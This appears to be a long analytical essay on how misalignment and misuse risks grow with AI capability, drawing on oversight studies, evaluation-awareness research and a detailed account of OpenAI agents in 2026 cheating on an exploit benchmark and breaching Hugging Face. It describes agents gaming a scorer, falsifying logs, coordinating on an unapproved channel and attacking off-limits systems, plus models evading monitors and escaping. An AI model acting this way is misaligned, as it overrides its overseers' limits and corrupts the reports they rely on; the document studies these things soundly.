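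One reason to give irreversible harm more weight is that it rules out learning from failure. If each new generation of AI carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 generations would be about 39%. People would probably respond to a recoverable catastrophe by reducing the risk from later systems, but an irreversible one would leave them no chance to do so. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

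Misuse, like misalignment, could do harm that people can't correct. Scher and colleagues count extreme concentrations of power among the survivable risks, but a dictatorship that used AI for surveillance and policing might be very hard to overthrow, leaving its victims alive but unable to correct what had gone wrong.

The four-factor formula handles irreversible harm badly because someone has to put a number on the loss of humanity's future, and a large enough number outweighs everything else in the calculation, however small the probability of the loss. People who agree that such a loss deserves extra weight can still disagree enormously about how much.

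### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the assumption that capability translates into harm. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*).

They first distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. They argue that intelligence is hard to define and that power determines AI's effects. Dwarkesh Patel makes a related point in *The mistake of conflating intelligence*. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, not because he is the best strategist on Earth. An AI system with brilliant plans but no money, permissions or followers could do very little.

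AI systems gain power through deployment, which takes time. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages: new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Developers have to turn a model into something useful, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. Caution slows adoption most where errors could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

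Self-improvement would not remove these limits, because they lie outside the AI system. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that better technical design cannot overcome them, and that people can control AI without first aligning it, by auditing and monitoring it and restricting its access. In terms of the four factors, slow adoption limits the number of tasks, limited power reduces the damage, and control lowers the share of failures that go uncorrected. Capability could then rise a long way without a similar rise in harm.

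Anthropic accepts part of this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company says that even self-improving AI could not learn what a drug does over decades of use, hold elections earlier than a constitution allows, or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. Such bottlenecks would still set the pace of change that most people feel. But that pace is a poor guide to the worst that could happen, because daily life can change slowly in a year that also contains a very destructive cyberattack.

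### How fast AI gains power

The main reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent. It argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption, rather than the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two figures partly measure different things, and neither shows how often doctors let AI make an important decision.

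AI companies can adopt a new model as soon as it works, because they are very skilled at using AI and face little regulation. Measurements at Anthropic support the AI Futures Project on this point, since Claude's share of the company's research rose sharply within months. Harm can also begin before a product reaches any customer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Intelligence and power are different, but the difference limits harm less when developers routinely give their most intelligent systems the power to act.

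Control may also become less reliable. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts that it would work against a far more capable AI. It points out that spy agencies have good computer security and still worry about whether their staff are loyal.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero. They consider numerical estimates of it ungrounded, because no similar past events or precise models exist to base them on. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not call speculative. It adds that uncertainty is no reason to act as if a danger did not exist. Even if the estimates are too weak to use in a precise calculation, the possibility of irreversible harm may still justify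 precautions.

Much of the dispute is about recursive self-improvement. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself recursively.

### Which harms have to wait

Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Attackers don't have to retrain a workforce or persuade a regulator. The harm depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand attacks and recover from them.

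Cyberattacks depend least on physical processes. Stealing data, shutting down a network or copying an AI system to another computer requires no factory, and one program can attack thousands of targets at once. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding certain software flaws, and that defenders came to rely on these tools. They admit that attackers had a large advantage for a time in the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Barak thinks that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers, but that attackers may adopt it first.

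Besides information, a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical laboratory skills, and the attacker has to avoid detection. AI can shorten the planning much more than the laboratory work, so suppliers and the police still have chances to intervene. However, the time an attacker needs to prepare does not limit how fast a contagious disease spreads after its release.

Job losses and a gradual handover of government to AI depend more on adoption, so the normal-technology argument applies best to them. A violent takeover by AI would probably combine fast and slow steps. In one scenario from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as summarised by Barak, an AI copies itself out of its developer's control and creates a virus. People desperate for a cure then give it computing power and physical resources. Barak finds a gradual series of less and less trustworthy models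 more realistic. In either case, a takeover that relied on laboratories and robots would give people some time to stop it, if they had noticed the earlier digital steps.

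## How misalignment changes as systems become more capable

The same flaw can cause more harm in a more capable AI system. The system may pursue a badly chosen goal more effectively, or gain resources that help it do so. Its work may become too difficult for people to judge, and it may pass the flaw on to systems it helps build. Each of these problems depends on conditions that may not hold.

### Stronger pursuit of a flawed goal

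Developers can't write down everything they want from an AI system, so they train it on something they can measure, such as a test score or a person's rating. For most ordinary behaviour, a higher score also means better work. But a more capable system can find more ways to raise its score, including some the developer never thought of and wouldn't want. For example, a weak programming model can only try to write code that passes the tests, while a stronger one might find a way to change the tests instead.

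In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt demonstrated the problem in a traffic simulation. They wanted short journeys but rewarded the AI controlling some of the cars for a high average speed. Small neural networks let cars join the motorway normally. Larger ones learned to hold cars back on the slip road, which raised the average speed by keeping the motorway traffic moving fast, but left the waiting cars stuck. The change came suddenly at a certain network size, so tests on smaller networks would have given no warning.

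The problem disappears if the measure matches the intention. Rewarding short journeys would have been enough here, but nobody has such a simple measure for good research or honest advice. Unlike a traffic controller, a capable language model can often work out what its user meant, but whether it acts on this depends on what its training rewarded.

### Subgoals that help with almost any goal

An AI system could seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Bostrom explained why in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), using two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating more digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His examples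 are preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving one's technology, and gaining more resources.

The pi calculator would have a reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it calculate more digits, and to stop people from switching it off. A more capable system has more reason to pursue such subgoals because it is more likely to achieve them. A chatbot that can only produce text gains little from a plan to take over a data centre.

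The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce. A model that learns from human writing may end up with goals much closer to ours than the pi calculator's are. More power is also useless for some goals, such as sorting one spreadsheet within the next minute, where a second data centre wouldn't help.

Instrumental convergence also assumes a system that pursues its goals consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) that language models don't start out that way. Developers have to train them to pursue goals, and this may be no easier than training them to have the right goals.

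### Work that people can no longer judge

Developers rely on people to tell good work from bad when they train and supervise a system. This becomes harder as the work goes beyond what people can do themselves. Conitzer worries that people who no longer understand an AI's research will let the research continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Judges already tend to defer to fairly simple programs that label a defendant "high-risk", and he expects people would find it much harder to contradict a superhuman system. In the most extreme case, people might understand a decision too little for their opinions to be useful.

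People don't always need to be as capable as a system to check its work, because computers can check some of it, such as formal proofs. Weaker AI systems can also help supervise stronger ones, an approach researchers call scalable oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well this works as the gap in ability grows.

Language models played four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge hears two models defend opposite answers and has to pick the right one. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for malicious behaviour hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to prevent an AI from escaping from a fictional company, while another model narrates what happens.

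The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale, which is best known from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

G is the overseer's rating in the game, and H is the opponent's. With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about 9% of the time.

A model's skill at one game can differ from its general ability. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. They then worked out how skill in each game changes with general ability, and estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent with a general rating 400 points higher.

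| Game | Estimated success rate of oversight | Whose skill rises faster with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Overseer's |
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer's |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Opponent's |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseer's |

Debate looks much safer than it is because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Oversight helps little at this gap in all four games, and it generally becomes less effective as the gap widens.

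The last column is more encouraging. In three of the games, greater general ability helps the overseer more than the opponent, so oversight could improve as AI advances, as long as overseers don't fall too far behind. Even in Backdoor Code, more capable models succeeded more often at making a backdoor that worked, but they weren't better at hiding it.

These percentages are a poor guide to how well supervision would work on real systems. The researchers instructed the models to be deceptive, many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and describing an escape in a game is very different from carrying one out. Skill can also reach a ceiling. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is far more intelligent than the other. If some kinds of oversight have a similar ceiling, an overseer that reaches it could supervise a much more capable system effectively.

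### Flaws passed on to successors

An AI system that helps build its successor can affect the successor's training data, code and tests. Ord warns of deliberate corruption, but flaws could also spread by accident. In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect disappeared when the two models had different origins, so a developer could reduce this risk by using data from an unrelated model.

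Each generation could also catch the flaws of the next. A trusted model would check a slightly stronger one, which would then check one stronger still, an approach Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. Smaller steps are easier to supervise, but every step has to succeed. If supervising a much stronger system directly would work 40% of the time, three smaller steps that each work 80% of the time would raise the overall chance of success to 51%, but three that each work only 70% of the time would lower it to 34%. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps.

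Engels and colleagues also calculate how long people could expect to stay in control if they had to repeat this regularly. If each round has a probability p of permanent loss of control, and the rounds are a time τ (tau) apart, the chance that people are still in control falls to one half after:

t = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

With p at 10%, this takes about 6.6 rounds. That is more than six years if developers build a new generation every year, but less than seven months if they build one every month. The formula assumes that p stays the same. If each trusted generation made the next one safer, p would fall and people could stay in control for much longer.

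Some developers and researchers hope AI will do much of this safety work itself. Conitzer thinks it makes sense to get help from AI but considers fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms. Building the AI that takes over the research would be people's last piece of alignment work, and they would have to get it right without knowing what situations that AI would face. He says even enthusiasts for the idea don't seem to feel ready for recursive self-improvement.

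### Wrong goals or random errors?

A system that seizes power has to work towards the same end for a long time. Hägele and colleagues tested whether the mistakes of current models look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or like a "hot mess", meaning behaviour that serves no goal at all. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is all bias, but if its answers vary between attempts, part of the error is variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. To measure it, the researchers generally had each model attempt every question at least 30 times.

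Models can become more reliable and more incoherent at the same time. Suppose an older model has an error of 0.40, split equally between bias and variance. A newer one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.02 is bias and 0.08 is variance. Both parts have shrunk, but incoherence, the share of the error that is random, has risen from 50% to 80%.

The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about safety. Across these tasks, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, even for repeated attempts at the same question. Attempts with unusually long reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more random.

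Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their ability to identify the lowest point improved faster than their ability to follow a steady path to it.

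Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable goal. An erratic system in charge of a power grid could do as much damage as a hostile one, but it wouldn't keep working against the people trying to fix it. Averaging several answers makes errors less random, but an AI acting in the world often can't do this because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

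The study is much weaker evidence about flawed training goals, because its tasks had clear targets and the researchers don't believe the models' training goals were meaningfully wrong. They warn that where a training goal differs from what the developer intended, the difference could account for most of the error as models get better at everything else. The study therefore doesn't contradict the traffic experiment, in which the reward was wrong.

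### Models that recognise tests

Safety tests are useful only if models behave the same way outside them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether language models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, also from 2025, examined signals inside 15 models and found that these signals distinguished tests from real use better in larger models.

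Models may behave better when they suspect a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions such as secretly withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

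Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. If a more capable successor misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is 2%, so it looks better aligned than the first model even though it isn't.

Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model, but also the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The first judgement depends partly on such tests. If the model recognises more of them as tests than its predecessors did, the measured improvement in alignment may overstate the real one.

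### What OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well AI can exploit software vulnerabilities. Each AI agent had to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. The most detailed account of what they did is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and Redwood Research.

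Many agents had impossible tasks. The ExploitGym paper estimates that the intended method can't work on about 30% to 40% of the target programs. On July 8, agents with such tasks started looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved.

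Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. They could have submitted those flags and received a perfect score. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would study the records of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI hadn't set one up.

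Hundreds of agents divided up the work. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier versions, and others tried to alter the records of their work or interfere with the scoring. One agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. These sacrifices are very different from the usual picture of an AI that protects itself no matter what, but they are consistent with instrumental convergence, since self-preservation is useful only as long as it serves the goal.

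This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents hoped to find records of other test runs there that would show how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them obtained working login credentials. The next day, agents gained access to files on the company's servers and then the ability to run their own code there. By early July 12, they had spread much further through its systems and reached private database records and code. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

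Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. METR thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. METR found no sign that the agents had by then discovered a general way to fool the scorer.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, rather than steal answers. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined it because they thought it would help the shared effort and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. A passage from the report, quoted in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that refused to take part after it recognised that another agent's activity was malicious.

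About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified small parts of them, apparently as tests. Whenever they explained why, the aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But an agent that learned to falsify its records reliably could use the same skill to hide its actions from its developer.

### Causes and evidence

The incident began with a flawed measure, because the task was impossible and cheating was the only way to get a passing score. Internet access, login credentials and control of other computers then became useful subgoals. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents wanted these things for their own sake, so the incident supports Bostrom's idea that a system can seek power to achieve an otherwise modest goal. It also shows that models can pursue an unwanted goal for days, at least as a group. Hägele and colleagues warn that this kind of failure can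 happen when the training goal is wrong.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, though OpenAI had turned off the model's cybersecurity filters for the test.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently encouraged some of the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, and blamed a failure of alignment as much as one of security.

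OpenAI had also seen part of the problem in early July, when heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal system. It investigated, wiped the system, including an earlier message board, on July 6, and approved new experiments the next day. By July 8, agents had set up another board, so they still tended to look for a channel after the first was removed.

The investigation shows how hard it can be to judge AI behaviour. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to examine. They left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The analysis agents also often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, a summary didn't make clear that an attacking agent's action was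 malicious and deceptive. METR saw no evidence that its analysis agents had lied, but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine and publish. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

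### Attacks nobody asked for

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how often models attack targets outside their task. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, published by The Next Web in September 2026, describes the results. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises a target through software or services it relies on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were off limits. The tests ran in a simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off.

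The newer model's rate is more than four times as high, but this could reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness to attack. If both models tried in 30% of runs, and Sol usually failed while Astra almost always succeeded, their completion rates would differ by about this much. Either way, an outsider would face more completed attacks from the newer model. The test was also designed for cybersecurity, so the figures don't measure how often either model would do something similar during ordinary office work.

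METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other developers' agents, and cites a report by the Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during the Institute's own cyber tests.

### The case for near-certain catastrophe

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI would lead to human extinction.

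Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves well enough, but nobody chooses the resulting goals or can identify them by inspecting the numbers. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraception. An AI that behaved well in training might similarly pursue something different once it had more options. They argue that very few of the goals it could end up with would be best served by keeping people alive, and that a superintelligence would be able to act on its goals.

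Yudkowsky and Soares also think developers would get only one chance, because methods tested on systems too weak to take over would have to work the first time on one that could. As Conitzer notes, the AI in the book's takeover story begins to think in concepts so different from ours that the safeguards meant to catch dangerous thoughts no longer detect them.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Soares and Yudkowsky, add that developers haven't solved much easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and the models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite efforts to stop them.

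These are good reasons to expect serious problems, but the conclusion is nearly certain only if every step of the argument is. If the argument had four steps, each with an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 41% chance of being true. Most experts' estimates are lower than that. Scher and colleagues say many put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

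Some critics expect alignment to become easier as AI improves. In *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the comparison between AI training and evolution. Evolution could not adjust a person's brain directly, whereas developers can examine and change every number in a model and respond to each thing it does. They also think models learn human values early, because human writing is full of them. On their view, a model that had good values before it became dangerous would tend to help developers keep its successors aligned, so the successors would inherit good values just as they might otherwise inherit flaws.

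The philosopher William MacAskill, in a 2025 review of the book, objects that an imperfectly aligned AI need not be catastrophic. He also thinks the argument depends too heavily on a sudden jump in capability. If progress is gradual, developers can study many systems that are nearly as capable as the first dangerous one, and use them to help with the research. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that even a small step may make a takeover possible, and that a system might hide its goals until then. How much developers can learn in advance therefore depends partly on whether they can detect a model that behaves well only because it expects a test.

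The Hugging Face incident does not clearly support either side. The agents were trying to get a good test score and showed no sign of aiming to replace humanity, so the incident is far from the disaster Yudkowsky and Soares predict. But it counts against the idea that a model that understands human values well will act on them, because the agents recognised the attack as unethical and joined it anyway. Belrose and Pope could point out that most of the agents ran on an unreleased prototype, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, also took part.

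## How misuse changes as systems become more capable

Even a perfectly aligned AI system can do great harm if its user wants it to. More capable AI gives many people skills that only a few used to have, so more people could carry out an attack. It also lets powerful people do without the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation they have always needed. Restricting access to AI would reduce the first risk but could make the second worse, because fewer people would control the strongest systems.

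### More people who could attack

Suppose one person in a million would attempt mass harm if they had the skills. If 10,000 people have them, the expected number of attackers is:

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01

If AI gives the same skills to 10 million people, the expected number of attackers rises to 10. The chance of at least one attacker rises from about 1% to nearly 100%, even though people are no more violent.

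These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that experts and beginners are equally likely to attack. But years of training probably screen out some dangerous people, so if AI makes that training unnecessary, the increase could be larger than in the example.

The example also leaves out most of what stops attacks. An attacker must get materials, have practical skill, avoid detection and overcome society's defences. Suppose each of these four obstacles stops 90% of the attackers who reach it. The 10 attackers would then carry out 0.001 successful attacks on average. If AI also helped with practical skill and avoiding detection, so that each of these stopped only half, the average would rise to 0.025.

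A few people do want to cause mass harm. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders predicted the apocalypse, then tried to start it with chemical and biological weapons. Police later found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, according to a historian Nielsen quotes. The cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured over 5,000. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for national policy on AI, fear that a similar group could do far more harm with AI's help.

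### Beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical skill in biology comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants received only safety training, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

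The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, which was not a significant difference.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62.

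The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not know enough to notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some AI systems already outperform experts on virology benchmarks. The trial suggests that such scores were a poor guide to what a beginner could do in a laboratory in 2025.

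The trial doesn't settle how much AI could help an attacker. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also old. Most dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. And 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, so more practised users might have got more help from the models.

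The trial was also easier than a real attack because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials secretly, and did the steps as separate, partly simplified exercises. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating the results either as a worst case or as evidence that a beginner could complete the whole project alone. They estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on the core tasks by about 1.3, far below the thousandfold increase in the example. Five participants succeeded without AI, which suggests that, for some beginners, access to a laboratory mattered more than access to a model.

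### Simulated and real cyberattacks

A cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory, so AI can carry out much more of it without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with a simulation called The Last Ones, in which a model has to take over a company's network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level exercises in breaking into software, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

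AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement from 3 successes to 6 could be chance. But the new version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so the ability was not unique to one company's model.

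The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* explains that the simulated networks had no monitoring and no security staff trying to stop the attack. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the April version could not reliably attack well-protected networks on its own. AISI is now building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did get past a real company's defences, although hundreds of them worked together.

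In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing and divided the work into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented login details.

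A state-backed group presumably had skilled hackers already, so this case is better evidence that AI saves attackers work than that it lets beginners carry out attacks. Saving work can still increase the harm, for example if it lets the same team attack ten times as many organisations.

### Attack and defence

Defenders can use the same skills. A model that finds software flaws is as useful to a company that wants to fix them as to a criminal who wants to exploit them. The effect on total harm therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

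Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology and in attacks on critical infrastructure. Power grids and water systems often run old software that operators can't easily update, because the system has to keep running or the software's maker has gone out of business, so some flaws go unfixed for years. An attacker needs only one flaw, so defenders have to deal with them all. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is much harder to attack.

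Barak expects defenders to eventually gain more from AI than attackers in cybersecurity. He argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that software is insecure partly because companies would rather pay programmers to add features than to look for bugs. If AI makes programming very cheap, companies can afford both. AI could also help prove mathematically that a complex program is free of certain kinds of errors.

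These positions are compatible because Barak mainly describes where software could end up, while Hendrycks and colleagues describe the systems in use now. The period in between is the difficult one. If attackers need 50 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and a hospital needs 60 days to install the fix, the hospital is vulnerable for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the hospital's to 20, the hospital is vulnerable for 19 days, even though it works three times as fast. A browser that updates itself within hours would be safe in both cases.

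Barak is less sure about biology. Society can monitor for new viruses, develop vaccines faster, stockpile better protective equipment and screen synthetic DNA orders. Most of these measures would also help against natural pandemics. But a vaccine takes time to develop, make and distribute, while a contagious virus keeps spreading by itself.

Defence can work even when destruction is cheap, but it may cost a lot. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which anyone can start for almost nothing. In 2014, the United States spent an estimated $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire. Much of that protection is in the design of buildings, and it developed over thousands of years. Society might not have as much time to develop defences against a new weapon.

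### What a few months' delay is worth

A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. It loses these controls once someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. Users can also retrain such a model to remove its refusals. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

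Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The estimate is based on general benchmarks, so the gap in a particular dangerous skill could be larger or smaller. But if the gap is similar, restrictions on the leading models delay widespread access to a new skill by only months. A company's promise to strengthen safeguards at certain capability thresholds doesn't change this, because it applies only to the company's own models.

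Large open-weight models also need expensive hardware, which keeps some people from using them at first. This barrier weakens quickly, because the price of a given level of performance has been falling several-fold each year.

Barak therefore sees refusals on biological and similar questions as a way to gain time to build better defences. A few months help much more in cybersecurity than in biology. Software companies with early access to a strong model can find and fix many flaws before anyone can exploit them with an open-weight model. Vaccine factories, stocks of protective equipment and systems for detecting new viruses take much longer to build, so work on them has to start well before a dangerous model exists.

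### Power without cooperation

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy going. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which a government is limited by its dependence on the police, the army and the intelligence services. It can't treat them, or the people they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both limits, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew.

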